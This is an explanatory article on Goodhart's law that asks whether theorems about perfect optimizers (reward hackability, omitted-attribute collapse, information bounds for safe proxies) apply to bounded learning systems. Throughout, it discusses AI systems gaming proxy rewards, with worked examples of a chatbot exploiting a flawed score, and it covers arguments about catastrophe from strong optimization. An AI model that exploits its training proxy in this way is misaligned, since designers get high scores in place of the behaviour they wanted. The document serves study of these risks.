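# Do Goodhart theorems about perfect optimizers apply to bounded learners?

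## Proxies, perfect optimizers and bounded learners

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in 1975 while advising the Bank of England, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to systems trained against a numerical score. Several theorems make the law precise by showing that when a score differs from what its designers want, the option with the highest score can be poor or even disastrous. Many of the proofs assume an optimizer that finds this option among all possible ones. Real learning systems search a small part of the possibilities, work from limited data and often stop early, so researchers disagree about how much the theorems imply for them.

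### Where the law comes from

Around 1970 Goodhart helped estimate how much money the British public would hold at a given level of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank of England used it as one argument for abolishing direct controls on bank lending because, if it held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. The new regime began in 1971. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the broad money supply then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and that his equation broke down within a couple of years. He attributes much of this to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying much higher interest. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, stayed stable. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and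 the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen to watch.

Goodhart described this pattern in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording: a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits Strathern with that wording, from 1997, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

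*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an everyday example. Students who know a subject usually do better in its exams, so marks are a fair measure of knowledge. But if the stakes are high enough, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge.

In both stories people reacted to the measure, but Goodhart's law doesn't require that. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms, and two of them need only selection. In the regressional kind, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. In the extremal kind, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The third kind involves an intervention that breaks the causal link between measure and goal, and the fourth involves other agents with goals of their own. A computer program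 that searches for high scores can therefore run into Goodhart's law even when no one is gaming the measure, and how badly depends on how strongly the score is optimized.

### The basic terms, on one small example

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. For a chatbot, it assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. The true objective is what the designer wants from those responses, and the proxy is the measure that training optimizes in its place. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large AI models build proxies from human annotations, labels from other AI models, or programs that check answers.

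*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example in which a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt. Response A has a true quality of 0.9, B has 0.6 and C has 0.4. The proxy gives 60 percent of its weight to true quality and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature on which C does extremely well. The resulting proxy scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. Before any optimization, the chatbot gives A and B 49 percent of the time each and C 2 percent of the time.

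This proxy correctly ranks the ordinary response A above the ordinary response B, but its argmax, the option with the highest proxy score in the whole set, is C, the worst of the three. A perfect optimizer always finds the argmax, so it would always return C. Response C is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that scores high on the proxy and low on the true objective. The proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair because the proxy ranks "always C" above "always A" and the true objective ranks them the other way round.

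Now replace the perfect optimizer with a weaker one. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. For three responses the consequences are a matter of arithmetic:

| Optimizer | Chance of returning C | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one draw) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
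| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| Best of 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 | 1.11 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 |
| Perfect optimizer | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Optimization pressure, or how strongly the process favours higher proxy scores, increases down the table. One way to measure it is the number of draws. Karwowski and colleagues instead use a parameter, α, in one of their two methods. The system chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best total reward obtainable after that action. A large α gives nearly random behaviour, and as α shrinks towards zero the system settles on the top-scoring action. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls this a Boltzmann optimizer and notes that every option has some chance of being chosen at any finite optimization pressure.

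True quality in the table rises at first because moderate selection mostly removes B. It falls after four draws, and from 19 draws onward it is lower than with no optimization. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes checking after each step whether the proxy rose and an independent measure of quality fell. He adds that this test can miss exploits that are present from the start or that raise the proxy without changing quality. Some proxy errors do no harm under any amount of selection. For example, a proxy that overstates every response by the same amount still ranks them all correctly.

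The last column shows KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new policy often gives responses that used to be rare. Always returning C, which has probability 0.02 under π₀, therefore gives a high value of log(1/0.02) = 3.91. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton use KL divergence to measure how far language models have moved from their starting policy, and find clean trends within any one training method. They warn against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model by trial and error, reached the same gain as best-of-n only at a much higher KL divergence, and a tiny, well-aimed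 change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL divergence.

### How learners fall short of the argmax

A bounded learner is a system with limited search, data, computation or range of policies, so it may not reach the argmax. These limits work in different ways.

A learner is limited by what it can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper who predicts whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the simplest predictor draws a straight line across the square. If the good mangoes sit in a patch in the middle, neither hard nor mushy, no straight line will separate them from the rest, however long the shopper trains.

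Finite data also limits a learner. The shopper wants to be right about future mangoes but can count mistakes only on those already eaten. A rule that fits this sample may depend on a coincidence. For example, an image classifier that has seen insects only on leaves may learn to detect leaves.

Search is also limited, even within the set of policies that a system could represent. Modern language models give a positive probability to every allowed sequence of words, as Wahi notes, but many sequences are too unlikely to appear in practice. If an exploit turns up once in a billion responses, best-of-100 sampling has about a one in ten million chance of finding it. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that a training algorithm may only ever reach part of the model class, in which case the network's effective range can be narrower than its size suggests.

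Early stopping means ending optimization before the proxy score reaches its maximum. Engineers do this to save computing time or because further training worsens results on fresh data. A penalty on KL divergence can have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues added one, the true score levelled off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy it was no higher than without the penalty.

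Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit its training equally well. Every learner needs one, because infinitely many rules agree on any finite set of examples and disagree elsewhere. The bias can be a hard restriction, like the straight line in the mango case, or a preference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fits data with a high-order polynomial and adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, wiggly curves can also pass through every point, but the model fits the straight line because it has the lowest penalty. The model can still produce a wiggly curve when the data follow one.

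### Splitting the shortfall into three errors

Learning theory has a standard way of accounting for these limits. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors: f*, the best one conceivable; f_F, the best in the family F that the system can represent; f_n, the member of F that does best on the n training examples; and f̃, the one that training actually returns. Writing E for the expected error on fresh data, the shortfall of the trained model splits as follows:

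E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the family. The second is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a sample. The third is the optimization error, which comes from limited search and early stopping.

A larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error unless more data comes with it. Because the training examples are only a sample, Bottou and Bousquet see little point in minimizing the error on them exactly. When computing time is the scarce resource, a rough method that gets through more examples can give better results. In their analysis of linearly parametrized models with a convex loss, stochastic gradient descent (many small, noisy corrections, each from one example) is among the worst optimizers but gives the best results on fresh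 data.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply this decomposition to Goodhart's law. They treat all three terms as nonnegative, which is right for approximation and estimation error but not always for optimization error, because a model whose training stops early can beat f_n on fresh data. More importantly, they observe that the decomposition measures distance from the best score on the *training objective*. If that objective is only a proxy, none of the terms includes the distance between the proxy and the true objective. In the three-response example, best-of-4 sampling falls 0.027 short of the maximum proxy score, which counts as optimization error, but its true quality is more than twice that of the perfect optimizer.

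The decomposition also reveals little about preferences among equally good solutions, because it measures the size of a shortfall and not which solution produced it. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition model six times from the same starting weights and on the same data, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points, so a decomposition of the error on those recordings would show almost no difference between the six models. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, the rates differed by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst.

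The formula also leaves out exploration, which matters for systems that learn by acting. It takes the training examples as given, but a reinforcement learner generates its own through the actions it tries, and it gets no feedback on states it never visits. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) therefore treats exploration as a factor alongside approximation and estimation error. Limited exploration could make Goodhart failures less likely or more likely, because the learner may miss an exploit, or may miss a better policy that would have kept it away from one.

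### What follows for a system that never reaches the argmax

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its proxy value. Suppose a theorem shows that J(π*) is low, where π* maximizes Ĵ over all policies. A learner returns a different policy π̂ with a lower proxy value. What does the theorem imply about J(π̂)?

A theorem about the argmax does not, by itself, show anything about a policy that only comes close to the maximum. In the example, a chatbot that always returned A would have a proxy value of 0.62, just short of the maximum of 0.64, and the best true quality available. But any policy with an average proxy value above 0.639 must return C at least 95 percent of the time, so the theorem's conclusion about the argmax applies to it almost entirely. How close a policy must get before this happens depends on the gap in proxy value between the best exploit and the best honest policy,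 which is 0.02 here and unknown for real systems.

Researchers have given broadly three answers, which differ most clearly on what happens as systems become stronger. One treats the argmax as the limit that better systems approach. On this view, larger models, more data and more computing power shrink all three errors, which moves a system down the table. True performance should therefore start to fall at some point, and today's good results are to be expected from systems still in the upper rows.

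Others hold that real learners are fundamentally different from perfect optimizers. Inductive bias shapes the path that training takes, and a system can become much more capable by getting better at A without drifting towards C. If so, proxy score and true performance can keep rising together, and any exploits will depend more on the particular learner and its training than on its distance from the maximum.

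A third group would restate the theorems for optimizers with a budget. Wahi, for instance, replaces the argmax over all policies with the argmax over those that a method can reach with a given number of samples, amount of training or KL divergence. A larger budget is then harmless or helpful until it lets the optimizer reach a policy where the proxy is seriously wrong, at which point it does damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves two similar results. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective, but a sufficiently constrained agent with a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo.

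## What the theorems prove and what each assumes about the optimizer

Theorems about proxies differ widely in what they assume about the optimizer, and these assumptions largely determine how much each theorem implies about a bounded learner. Some theorems compare pairs of policies and involve no optimizer. Others describe what happens as a system approaches the highest possible proxy score, or assume an agent that picks the exact argmax.

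### Pairs of policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make true performance worse. They define "optimising" as any search that tends to move towards higher proxy scores, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They assume nothing about the search's path, because reinforcement learning often settles on policies far from optimal and can then improve suddenly.

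Their definition makes the idea of a hackable pair exact. A proxy value Ĵ and a true value J are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count as reversals, so a pair is clearly unhackable if the two functions are *equivalent*, meaning that they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The remaining question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

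The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since ignoring the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the ranking of two outcomes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are worth more than one.

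Giving rooms of different value the same proxy reward can also make the proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

A perfect optimizer would do no harm in that last case, because cleaning all three rooms earns both the highest proxy score, 3, and the highest true value, 5.5. But a weaker robot that has so far cleaned only the kitchen might learn to clean the attic and bedroom instead, which would raise its proxy score from 1 to 2 and lower its true value from 3 to 2.5. So hackability can matter for a bounded learner even when fully maximizing the proxy would also maximize the true value.

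### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The unhackable examples above depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks some policies in the wrong order. For example, cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while cleaning only the attic nine times out of ten, and otherwise doing nothing, has a value of 0.9 on both.

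Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open subset. This means the set has at least one policy for which any small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent. So if neither the proxy nor the true objective is constant on the set, and they order the policies even slightly differently, they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

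The proof relies on visit counts. The visit count of a state *s* and action *a* is the expected number of times that a policy takes *a* in *s*, with later times counting for less:

F(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at time t),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward R(s,a) multiplied by F(s,a). Value is therefore linear in visit counts. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, all policies with the same true value lie on a flat surface, and so do all policies with the same proxy value.

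Each function has a flat surface of constant value through any given policy in the open subset. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the nearby space into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy is higher and the true value lower than at the starting policy. Because the subset is open, it contains policies in that wedge, so the pair is hackable. The two surfaces must therefore coincide if the pair is unhackable. Because both functions are linear, all their surfaces are then parallel, and any two policies that tie on one function also tie on the other. Unhackability also rules out opposite orders, so the two functions must rank all policies in the same order.

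In the three-response chatbot example, the visit counts are the probabilities of A, B and C, which start at 49, 49 and 2 percent. Moving one percentage point from A to C raises the average proxy score by 0.0002 and lowers true quality by 0.005, so a harmful step is available from the start. Best-of-4 sampling begins from the same policy but mostly moves probability from B to A, which raises both the proxy score and true quality. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but whether a learner takes it depends on how the learner searches.

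Corollary 2 shows that a learner cannot avoid the problem by considering only policies that already do well on the proxy. For any ε > 0, the set of policies within ε of the best value contains an open subset, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Theorem 1 therefore covers a learner that stops just short of the maximum as fully as one that explores every policy. The theorem also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1.

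But the corollary doesn't establish how large the loss is. In the chatbot example, policies within 0.001 of the maximum proxy score nearly always return C, so their true quality ranges only from 0.400 to 0.425. Reversals occur among these policies but are small, and the serious loss of true quality happened before the proxy score got this close to its maximum.

### Finite sets and neural networks

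For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every true reward function has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The idea of the proof is to turn the true reward function gradually into its opposite. Along the way, the ranking of some pair of policies must reverse, and the two become tied just before it does. The reward function at that point no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it hasn't yet reversed the order of any pair.

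*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Two policies are too few, for example, because if the true objective ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy must either give the same ranking or reverse it. With three policies whose visit counts don't lie on one line, a proxy can rank the best one first and the other two equal.

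The finite case includes all deterministic policies in a finite environment, so it covers the robot's original eight policies. The guarantee is only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the proxy a designer writes down may still be hackable.

Neural networks fit neither theorem neatly. Their action probabilities vary continuously with their weights, so in the idealized mathematics their policies are not a finite set. But a language model can meet vastly more contexts than it has weights, so its policies form a thin surface that contains no open subset of the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues only partly resolve the case of infinite sets without an open subset. They give one such set that allows an interesting unhackable pair and another on which the same proxy fails.

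The wedge argument still works if we apply it directly to the weights. Let g be the gradient of the true value, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and let ĝ be the gradient of the proxy. If both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, a small step along ĝ/|ĝ| − g/|g| raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Such a step therefore exists for almost any network with an imperfect proxy. Ordinary gradient ascent steps along ĝ instead, and a small enough step along ĝ raises the true value whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees.

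Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishwashing. That makes the two reward functions hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a policy. They suggest that later work could ignore small differences in true value or weight each pair of policies by how likely a learner is to encounter it.

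A proxy can be hackable even when it ranks every individual option correctly. Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 as before, but the proxy scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. An equal mixture of A and C has a higher true quality than B (0.65 versus 0.60) but a lower proxy score (0.65 versus 0.80). A perfect optimizer would still return A, the best response.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition "particularly strict", and one of its proofs applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired proxy. On that set, unhackability means only that the policy scoring higher on the proxy does not score lower on the true reward. This is much easier to achieve than unhackability on all policies. It also reintroduces the perfect optimizer, since one of the two policies maximizes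 the repaired proxy.

### Resources flowing away from what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out something people care about. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lower bound. Human utility U rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. For example, the designers of a recommendation system might care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, yet reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure.

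A robot then changes the world over time. It can take almost any route, but the model assumes "complete optimization", meaning that the proxy converges to the highest value any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The robot need not reach the argmax at any particular moment.

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy rewards. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been the best one. The argument assumes that the robot uses every opportunity to raise the proxy. A robot that stops early may leave the omitted attributes well above their bounds.

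True utility can rise even when an omitted attribute falls to its lower bound. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, resource limits require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that rewards only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is a clear loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4.

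Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as we like. For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, moving the state far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every u and every proxy that omits attributes, a sufficiently low bound on an omitted attribute forces true utility down to u or below in the limit. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition, because sacrifices that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so.

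The proof uses complete optimization only to ensure that the robot's proxy score passes a threshold. Let that threshold, M, be the highest proxy score among feasible states with utility of at least u. Every feasible state that scores above M then has utility below u. Such states exist if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, because the robot can lower it and spend the freed resources on the proxy. A robot that approaches the maximum proxy score must therefore pass M. Any weaker optimizer that passes M also ends up with utility below u.

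The threshold's distance from the maximum depends on which outcome we are worried about. If beauty in Neth's example can fall as low as −10, the highest possible proxy score is about 4.322. Every state that scores above 4.260 is worse than the starting point (2, 2), so a learner that comes within about 1.4 percent of the maximum has certainly reduced utility. Utility is certain to be below zero only if the score exceeds 4.318. A learner that stops at 4.30 has therefore reduced utility, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that utility has fallen below zero.

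Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that overoptimization happens regardless of the robot's algorithm. Given their assumptions, this is true in the limit. But as Neth points out, we can't infer how fast it happens without further assumptions about the path the process takes.

The same model also has results about short runs. If we know only that the robot raises the proxy, even a moment's optimization is risky, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Theorem 3 gives a better guarantee for an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the proxy. If the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, any sufficiently small change from the starting state that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This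 result suits a bounded learner better than the limit theorems do, but it requires the designer to know which attributes matter most. The paper's suggestion is to update the proxy regularly, as different attributes come to matter most.

### Objections to the resource model

Neth objects that dropping attributes is only one way to build a proxy. Another is to keep every attribute but get the weights wrong, for example by using x + y when the true utility is a weighted sum. A third is to track something people don't value in itself but that usually accompanies what they do value. The proof of Theorem 1 extends to some proxies of this last kind, because it requires only that the proxy, not true utility, rise with the attributes the proxy rewards. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* addresses the objection and shows that some proxies that include every attribute but weigh the tradeoffs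 differently can also lead to bad outcomes in the limit.

The theorems about omitted attributes may not apply to current AI systems. A reward model that learns from human ratings may respond to every attribute people care about but weigh some of them badly, and the theorems do not cover that case.

Neth also finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough. In the original two-attribute example, the condition holds, yet optimization from (2, 2) raises utility. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose utility can never fall below −100. Then every affordable state has a utility of at least −100, however far we push an attribute down, so the set of such states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a lower limit on utility doesn't make the proxy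 any better. If we map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1, maximizing happiness alone still leads to the same corner.

He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. Some attribute omitted from the proxy must start above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound must be worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were. In the example, the condition holds when starting from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), which matches the actual outcomes. It also assumes less about the utility function, since it depends only on how the function ranks states.

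Actual Balance is a better account of when the endpoint is bad, but the argument still relies on Theorem 1 and therefore still assumes that the optimizer converges on the proxy's maximum. Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run and that a theory of short-run failure would need more specific assumptions about optimization.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the strongest assumptions about the optimizer. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must commit to the proxy before the agent learns which outcomes are achievable. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on outcomes.

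The authors ask how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain for the agent's average performance to reach a safety threshold, V†, which lies between two baselines. One is the best performance of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other baseline, V̄, is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. The authors expect this to be close to zero and far below the fallen robot's reward, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

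Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the number of bits:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

I(r\*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, or how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. The probability p is an agent's best chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of true reward in the arbitrary-goal baseline, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads.

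The paper explains the bound with a toy case, to which we can add numbers. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable. Imagine sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so for the agent to be safe half the time, a safe outcome must have the highest proxy reward in about half the groups. By chance, this would happen in only 1 percent of them. Raising the share from 1 percent to half takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

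That is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The paper gets a prohibitive amount by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are entire histories of prompts, data and logs. It suggests that specifying one such history might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. However, the bound depends on how many bits it takes to *find* a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. The two numbers are similar only if safe histories are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. This may well be true, but the theorem takes it as an input and does not prove it.

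The theorem also makes two independence assumptions. The first is that the set of achievable outcome distributions carries no information about which outcomes are good. The second is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models, by contrast, work only because similar outcomes tend to have similar values.

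Theorem 2 relaxes the second assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. Outcomes in a cell share the same true reward, and different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching a cell. The authors argue that this changes little if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, since reaching the cell is then no easier than reaching any one of its members. But if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand. The multiplier 1/p then falls from a million to about a thousand.

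The proof assumes a perfect optimizer, which always takes the best available result. What happens therefore depends only on the proxy and the set of achievable outcome distributions. It makes no difference which policies lead to which results, and the paper has the agent break ties by outcome to preserve this. But the link between policies and results is what makes an uninformed policy safe in this model, since most policies an agent might pick blindly do little harm. A learner that starts from such a policy and moves only a short distance keeps some of that safety, which is why the paper can also prove that a sufficiently constrained agent may improve on the status quo.

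*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that current systems often differ from its agent. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the system with fixed weights, so it isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might still behave as if it were. The paper leaves for future work the question of when such systems are safe.

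### What each result quantifies over

| Result | What it quantifies over | What the optimizer must do | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 and Corollary 2 | Pairs of policies, in any set with an open subset, including near-optimal policies | Nothing | Every non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy reverses at least one pair |
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2 (corrected) | Pairs of policies, in a finite set whose visit counts don't lie on one line | Nothing | Some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy reverses no pair |
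| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 1 | The optimum on which the process converges | Converge on the proxy's maximum | Omitted attributes end at their lower bounds |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | The limit of every complete optimization process | Approach the proxy's maximum, though passing a threshold is enough | True utility falls as low as we like, if lower bounds allow |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 3 | States near the starting point | Waste no resources | A well-chosen proxy improves true utility |
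| Neth, Actual Balance | The optimum on which the process converges | Converge on the proxy's maximum | The final state is worse than the starting state |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Theorems 1 and 2 | The exact optimum, averaged over environments and true rewards | Find the argmax in a known environment | Safe average performance requires a minimum number of bits |

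## The case that perfect optimization is the limit stronger systems approach

The theorems that assume complete optimization would matter a great deal for bounded learners if those learners were steadily approaching it. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. Developers, and the competition between them, favour systems with higher proxy scores.
2. Stronger systems find higher-scoring policies.
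3. The closer a system gets to the maximum score, the better the theorems about the maximum describe it.

People who argue this way can treat the perfect optimizer like the frictionless surface in mechanics, an idealization that gives better predictions the smoother the real surface is. Their argument doesn't depend on any system reaching the argmax.

### Pressure towards higher scores

In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński expect strong, general optimization pressure on agents powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building such an agent apply that pressure, and an agent that capable would probably go on to optimize itself. They make an exception for a system whose makers run known algorithms with large amounts of computing power and then somehow prevent it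 from modifying itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, put the probability of strong pressure at 75 percent.

But strong competitive pressure doesn't necessarily push systems towards the maximum of any one proxy. Developers train on one score and test on others, customers abandon products that don't work, and a company that notices an exploit can change the proxy. Competition therefore selects partly for the true objective. Some of the worry remains, because this process removes only the exploits that somebody notices.

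### From higher scores to the maximum

The claim that stronger systems score higher on the proxy is close to a mathematical truth. Suppose a weak system finds the policy with the highest proxy score in a set Π₁, and a stronger one does the same in a larger set Π₂ that contains Π₁. The stronger system's policy can't have a lower proxy score, but it can have a lower true value. In the three-response example, a chatbot that optimizes perfectly but can give only A or B returns A. Adding C raises the best proxy score from 0.62 to 0.64 and lowers the true quality of the chosen response from 0.9 to 0.4.

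Scores that keep rising but cannot pass a ceiling must converge, though not necessarily to the proxy's maximum. For example, a chatbot that keeps improving but never produces C will converge on 0.62. Scores approach the maximum only if the growing sets of policies eventually include some that score arbitrarily close to it, and the system finds them.

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, shows with an example how strong selection magnifies small differences between targets. An optimizer draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, it keeps a number near the top of the range about 51 percent of the time and one near the bottom otherwise. If it keeps the number furthest from 0.501 instead, the split is 49 to 51, so a handful of trials would not distinguish the two targets. With 10,000 draws, the first target almost always produces a number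 near 1 and the second a number near 0. Tests on a weak optimizer could therefore miss an error in the target that completely changes what a strong optimizer chooses.

The loss in this example is tiny, however. A number near 1 is 0.499 away from 0.501, and the greatest possible distance is 0.501. A simple bound explains why. If the proxy is never wrong by more than δ for any policy, then

J(π\*) ≥ max J − 2δ,

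where π\* is the policy that maximizes the proxy. At worst, the proxy overrates the policy it selects by δ and underrates the best one by δ. Small errors everywhere can't cause a disaster, even for a perfect optimizer. The limit argument needs at least one place where the proxy is badly wrong.

### Goodhart's Curse

A search can find such places without anyone intending it to. The entry *Goodhart's Curse* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains how. Yudkowsky coined the name, which combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis.

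The simplest case is an auction. An item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. The bids are right on average, but the winner is probably someone who bid too much. Similarly, a person who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated its value.

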